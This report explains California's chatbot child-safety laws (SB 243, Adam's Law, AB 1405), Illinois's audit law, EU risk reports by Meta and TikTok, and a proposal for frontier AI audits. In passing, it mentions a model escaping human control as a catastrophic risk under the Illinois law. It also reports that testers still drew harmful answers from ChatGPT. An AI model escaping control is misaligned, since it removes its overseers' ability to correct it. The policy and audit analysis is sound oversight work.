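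OpenAI also chooses the winners, through a panel of its own experts and advisers. One criterion is how well a project complements the company's internal research. Researchers must send OpenAI an interim update and a final report, but they don't have to publish. OpenAI strongly encourages publication, and most academics want to publish anyway. Still, requiring publication of every funded study would be a small burden on the company and would make it harder for an unwelcome result to stay private.

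Accepting the money can also make some research harder. Matias and Epps found in their own projects that grieving families who blame a technology company won't talk to scientists it has funded. Those families know things about a teenager's last months that aren't in any chat log. Matias and Epps would prefer AI companies to commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, much more than the current grants provide.

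## Who checks AI companies' remedies today, and with what powers?

As of December 2026, most outside checks on chatbots' protections for teenagers come from researchers using invented accounts and from lawyers who sue the companies. California has passed a law that requires independent audits, but the first aren't due until January 2029. Even then, companies won't have to prove that their protections reduce harm.

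So far, legislators have mostly required companies to offer features or report on them, rather than to show that the features work.

### California's first chatbot law

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant like ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot.

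The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

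From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations needed a referral. If one chatbot names a hotline in 9,000 of 10,000 such conversations and another does so in 20,000 of 60,000, the second chatbot's company would report more than twice as many referrals, even though its chatbot missed two-thirds of the conversations that needed one. The law limits the report to the listed items, so companies can't include the number of conversations that needed a referral.

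Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law sets no standard for how well a protocol has to work, so a company with a poor one may still be complying.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular audits by independent third parties, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature. After legislators weakened the bill, Common Sense Media and other child safety groups withdrew their support and backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, Tech Policy Press reported.

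The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) came closest to requiring results. It would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. That standard would have been very hard to meet, since a year later determined testers could still get harmful answers from ChatGPT in most of their tests.

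### From a ballot proposal to Adam's Law

OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Three months after the veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required annual independent safety audits and had the state's attorney general enforce the rules. Some online safety groups thought its protections were insufficient, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

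Legislation replaced the ballot proposal. By April, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, was writing about the ballot proposals in the past tense and arguing that the legislature should handle the subject. It opposed the legislature's bill, SB 1119, unless it was amended. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took part in the negotiations. Newsom signed SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026.

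Most of the duties in *SB 1119* (full text at GovBuddy, 2026) begin on 1 July 2027. A company must use age information from the user's device or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. This could help keep teenagers out of the adult version, provided the device has the right age.

The strictest rules are about time. Under Adam's Law, a child can by default chat for no more than an hour in one session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. On TikTok, by contrast, teenagers could get past the 60-minute limit by entering a passcode. A child who reaches the two-hour limit can still open a competitor's chatbot, because the limit applies to each company separately. Push notifications must also be off by default, as must the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over.

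The rules on emergencies are looser. If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line, or both. A company that chooses the crisis line may not have to tell a parent until it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. It must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which should help families find out what happened.

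This duty also depends on what the company detects, so a company with a poor classifier or too few reviewers will have fewer emergencies to act on. OpenAI applied a very similar test, an "imminent and credible risk", when it decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

The new law may also leave a temporary gap. It removes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour break reminder, and does not delay their removal. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so those duties would end six months before the new ones begin. The suicide protocol requirement stays in force throughout.

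Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. In the earlier worked example, the company preferred the strong tool once its expected liability passed $54.75 million a year. One negligent violation affecting about 11,000 children would carry a maximum penalty above that amount. Families can also sue over actual harm caused by a breach of the main safety rules, but not over a missed audit.

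### The audits due by 2029

Adam's Law requires companies to check by January 2028, before the audits begin, that representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Such a test might have caught many of the "buried" features on social media. Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.

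The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years. The auditor has to report whether the company has policies for complying with the law and follows them. The report must also document how the company tested whether its measures work.

That is the closest the law comes to requiring proof, but it doesn't specify what the tests should measure or what result is good enough. A company could probably comply by reporting how its model answered 1,000 prompts, which wouldn't measure outcomes.

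A chatbot can also change a lot in two years. The law requires an extra audit before a major change that increases the risk to children, but the company determines whether the risk has increased through its own risk assessment. OpenAI might not have expected ChatGPT for Teens to name hotlines less often.

A companion law bars auditors from checking their own work, having a financial interest that would impair their independence, or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The company can still choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did.

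Most of these rules may not apply to the first audits. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and the second should apply because AB 1405 passed. That version leaves the detailed rules on independence to AB 1405, but the state's register of auditors doesn't have to open until 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. If a company finishes its audit in 2028, its auditor will have to be an independent third party but may not have to follow the detailed rules.

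The public won't see much of the audit results. A company has to post only a "high-level summary" of each audit. It sends a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can get the whole report only for cause and must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, but the final law doesn't. The Senate Committee on Appropriations had expected that requirement to involve major costs every year (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026).

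Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption would almost certainly have covered Character.AI, whose app and data drew a $10 million offer in bankruptcy. Small companies that sell companionship may go longest without an audit, even though they have some of the strongest reasons to encourage users to become attached.

### Illinois and Congress

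Illinois also requires outside audits, but its July 2026 law covers catastrophic risks rather than protections for teenagers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so a chatbot's part in one teenager's suicide wouldn't qualify. The law also counts only certain causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control.

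From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Parents in California will see less than that. But the Illinois audits check whether companies follow their own published standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company that sets itself a low standard could pass.

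Congress hasn't required audits of the most advanced AI developers. MLex (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would do so and would override some state laws on auditing and incident reporting. The bill hadn't advanced by September. OpenAI says it prefers federal rules, but it supported both the Illinois law and AB 1405.

### What Meta and TikTok left out of their European reports

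Europe's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their own risks. Each year, they must assess how their services might harm users, including minors' physical and mental health, and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's 2025 assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits.

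The assessments listed many tools but gave no figures on whether they worked. The internal documents showed that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time controls, break reminders and parental controls. They also showed that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use a break reminder they had to switch on themselves, and that TikTok's leaders had initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%.

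Tools can't achieve much under those conditions. If 2% of teenagers use a tool and each spends 30 fewer minutes a day on the app, average daily use falls by 0.6 minutes. In the test of TikTok's time limit, use fell by 1.5 minutes a day, though the company's 5% ceiling would have allowed a fall of about 5.4 minutes.

Both companies also tracked compulsive use, late-night use and unwanted contact from adults. Internal studies suggest that each had classed use by millions of American minors as harmful or problematic. Very little of this appeared in the European assessments. Meta organised its assessments around 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams, which makes it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

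The comparison is limited because the assessments were about Europe, while the documents were mostly about American users. Many of the documents also came from a filing by school districts that are suing the companies and had a strong incentive to choose the worst examples. The adoption rates, however, came from the companies' own data.

The word "effective" gives regulators a standard to enforce. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, partly because its risk assessment and countermeasures were inadequate. But the figures became public through lawsuits. American courts can make a company hand over internal documents, a process called discovery, so the right to sue under California's laws could help the public learn how well a remedy works even if the family loses.

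| Law | Must a remedy exist? | Must the company report on it? | Must anyone show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Yes, including the number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Yes, from July 2027 | Yes, including summaries of audits | Auditors must document the company's tests, but there is no pass mark |
| Illinois | Only for catastrophic risks | Yes, including redacted audits, from 2028 | Auditors check compliance, not results |
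| European Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, every year | Measures must be "effective", but Meta and TikTok gave no figures |

### A proposal for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more demanding audits than California's. Outside experts would use confidential information to verify the safety claims of companies that build the most capable models. Much of the proposal concerns risks such as cyberattacks and stolen models, but it also covers addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

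Auditors would examine the whole company, not just its models. This matters for crisis alerts because a test of the model can't reveal that the company employs too few people to review what its classifier flags.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum for the most capable AI |
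| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and examine the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's inner workings and training, records of the company's decisions, and interviews with staff. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT wouldn't count as an audit by this definition, because the testers used ordinary accounts.

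Brundage and colleagues want to keep auditors independent by making them disclose their financial ties and by standardising their contracts, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting the new job. The researchers also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

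Under one proposal, audit findings would expire when the facts behind them change. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated tests would run continuously. If ChatGPT stopped naming hotlines after an update, those tests could detect it in days, whereas a Californian auditor might not check for two years.

Several contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that already assess AI models. They know the subject well, but their organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

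### Could the audits fail?

An audit can become a formality, as certification under Responsible Care may have done. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own tests instead of just confirming the company's. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees audits of company accounts. California has some of these powers under AB 1405, which lets the state investigate complaints and remove an auditor from its register but doesn't require surprise repeat tests like those in Gujarat.

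Companies worry about secrecy, but Brundage and colleagues point out that they already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, and the public would get a summary. This would protect trade secrets, but other experts couldn't check the auditors' judgement against the evidence. METR has already run into this problem at Anthropic.

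There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered accreditation and letting small teams combine their skills, but admit that expanding quickly without lowering quality will be difficult. BSA, a software industry group, told MLex that California was moving too fast because AI standards are still developing. That worry is reasonable for audits of catastrophic risk, where few people agree on what to measure, but much less convincing for a one-hour time limit, which anyone can test with a phone and a clock.

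Deep audits would be expensive, especially for small companies. The proposal's levels reduce this burden because only the leading companies would be asked to aim for AAL-2, and automation could make repeated tests cheaper. But very cheap audits may be worthless, as they often were in Gujarat.

### What can outsiders learn without the company's data?

Researchers can use test accounts to answer some important questions, and they can repeat the tests after every update. But testers who pose as 13-year-olds may be breaking a company's terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues favour "safe harbours", which would legally protect outside evaluators.

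| Question | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Can a teenager get past the time limit? | A test account |
| Does the chatbot name a hotline when it should? | Test accounts, and clinicians to choose the messages |
| Does a simulated crisis lead to an alert? | Linked test accounts |
| How many families have linked their accounts? | Company records |
| How many real emergencies does the system miss? | Real conversations, including those the classifier didn't flag |
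| Do alerts reach parents in time? | The company's timestamps, and parents' own accounts |
| Are teenagers better off? | Company records, phone data and teenagers' own answers |

Missed emergencies are hard to count even with full access. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier at its medium threshold didn't flag 989,911 conversations, ten of which were dangerous. An auditor who read a random 10,000 of the unflagged conversations would have about a 10% chance of finding even one of the ten.

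An auditor would find missed emergencies much faster by reading only the conversations that scored between the classifier's low and medium thresholds. That range contained eight of the ten missed conversations and about 40,000 harmless ones, so the auditor would find about one missed emergency in every 5,000 conversations, compared with one in every 99,000 among all the unflagged ones. But the auditor would need the classifier's scores, which only the company has.

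Auditors could also work backwards from known emergencies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm from AI products already in use, and Adam's Law creates a limited version. Outsiders will be able to report child safety incidents directly to companies, and the attorney general must start accepting complaints by January 2028.

If a family agreed, an auditor could find the conversations that preceded a suicide attempt and check whether the classifier flagged them, whether anyone read them and when the parent got an alert. These cases could show which step failed, but they wouldn't be typical, because a family that never learns about the conversations can't report them.

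### A study that a company could run

A company could test whether a feature helps teenagers by giving it to a randomly chosen group first, as OpenAI could have done with ChatGPT for Teens.

The one-hour session limit would be a good feature to test. Companies have to build it for California and can't withhold it from children there after July 2027, but they could introduce it gradually in states that don't require it.

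Suppose OpenAI invited only teenagers in those states who chat for more than an hour at a stretch at least once a week, since the limit would hardly affect anyone else. If 6,000 families agreed, an outside team could randomly divide them into three groups of 2,000.

| Group | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| B | No limit | Limit | Limit |
| C | No limit | No limit | Limit |

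The team would compare group A with groups B and C for the first eight weeks, then groups A and B with group C for the next eight. All groups would get any new model at the same time, so an update alone couldn't explain a difference between them.

Before the study began, the team would publish its plan and name one main outcome, such as sleep on school nights, measured by a wristband. Fixing the outcomes in advance would prevent anyone from later picking whichever one looked best. The team would also record total phone use, to see whether teenagers moved to another app, and ask them whether they felt they had lost a source of help.

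If teenagers' average sleep has a standard deviation of an hour, the first comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five minutes a night, even if a quarter of the families dropped out. Clear evidence of almost no difference would also be useful, because parents would know not to rely on the limit for better sleep.

The outside team would get the sleep and phone data directly from families, and OpenAI would supply its usage records under a contract signed in advance. OpenAI could correct factual errors, but it couldn't delay or block publication. The team would also use test accounts to confirm that the limit worked and that teenagers couldn't switch it off.

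The families who volunteered might be more careful than most, and some teenagers would borrow another account. The study would also be far too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts.

Studies of parent alerts need a different design, because it would be wrong to withhold alerts at random. Researchers could send every alert but vary the advice that comes with it, for example by giving half the parents a short guide to talking with their child. After a week and after three months, they could ask the families whether parent and child had talked and whether the teenager had got help. The company's records would show how long each alert took to arrive.

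No law requires a company to run either study. But a company that did would have much better evidence to give its auditor in 2029 than its model's answers to a list of prompts.
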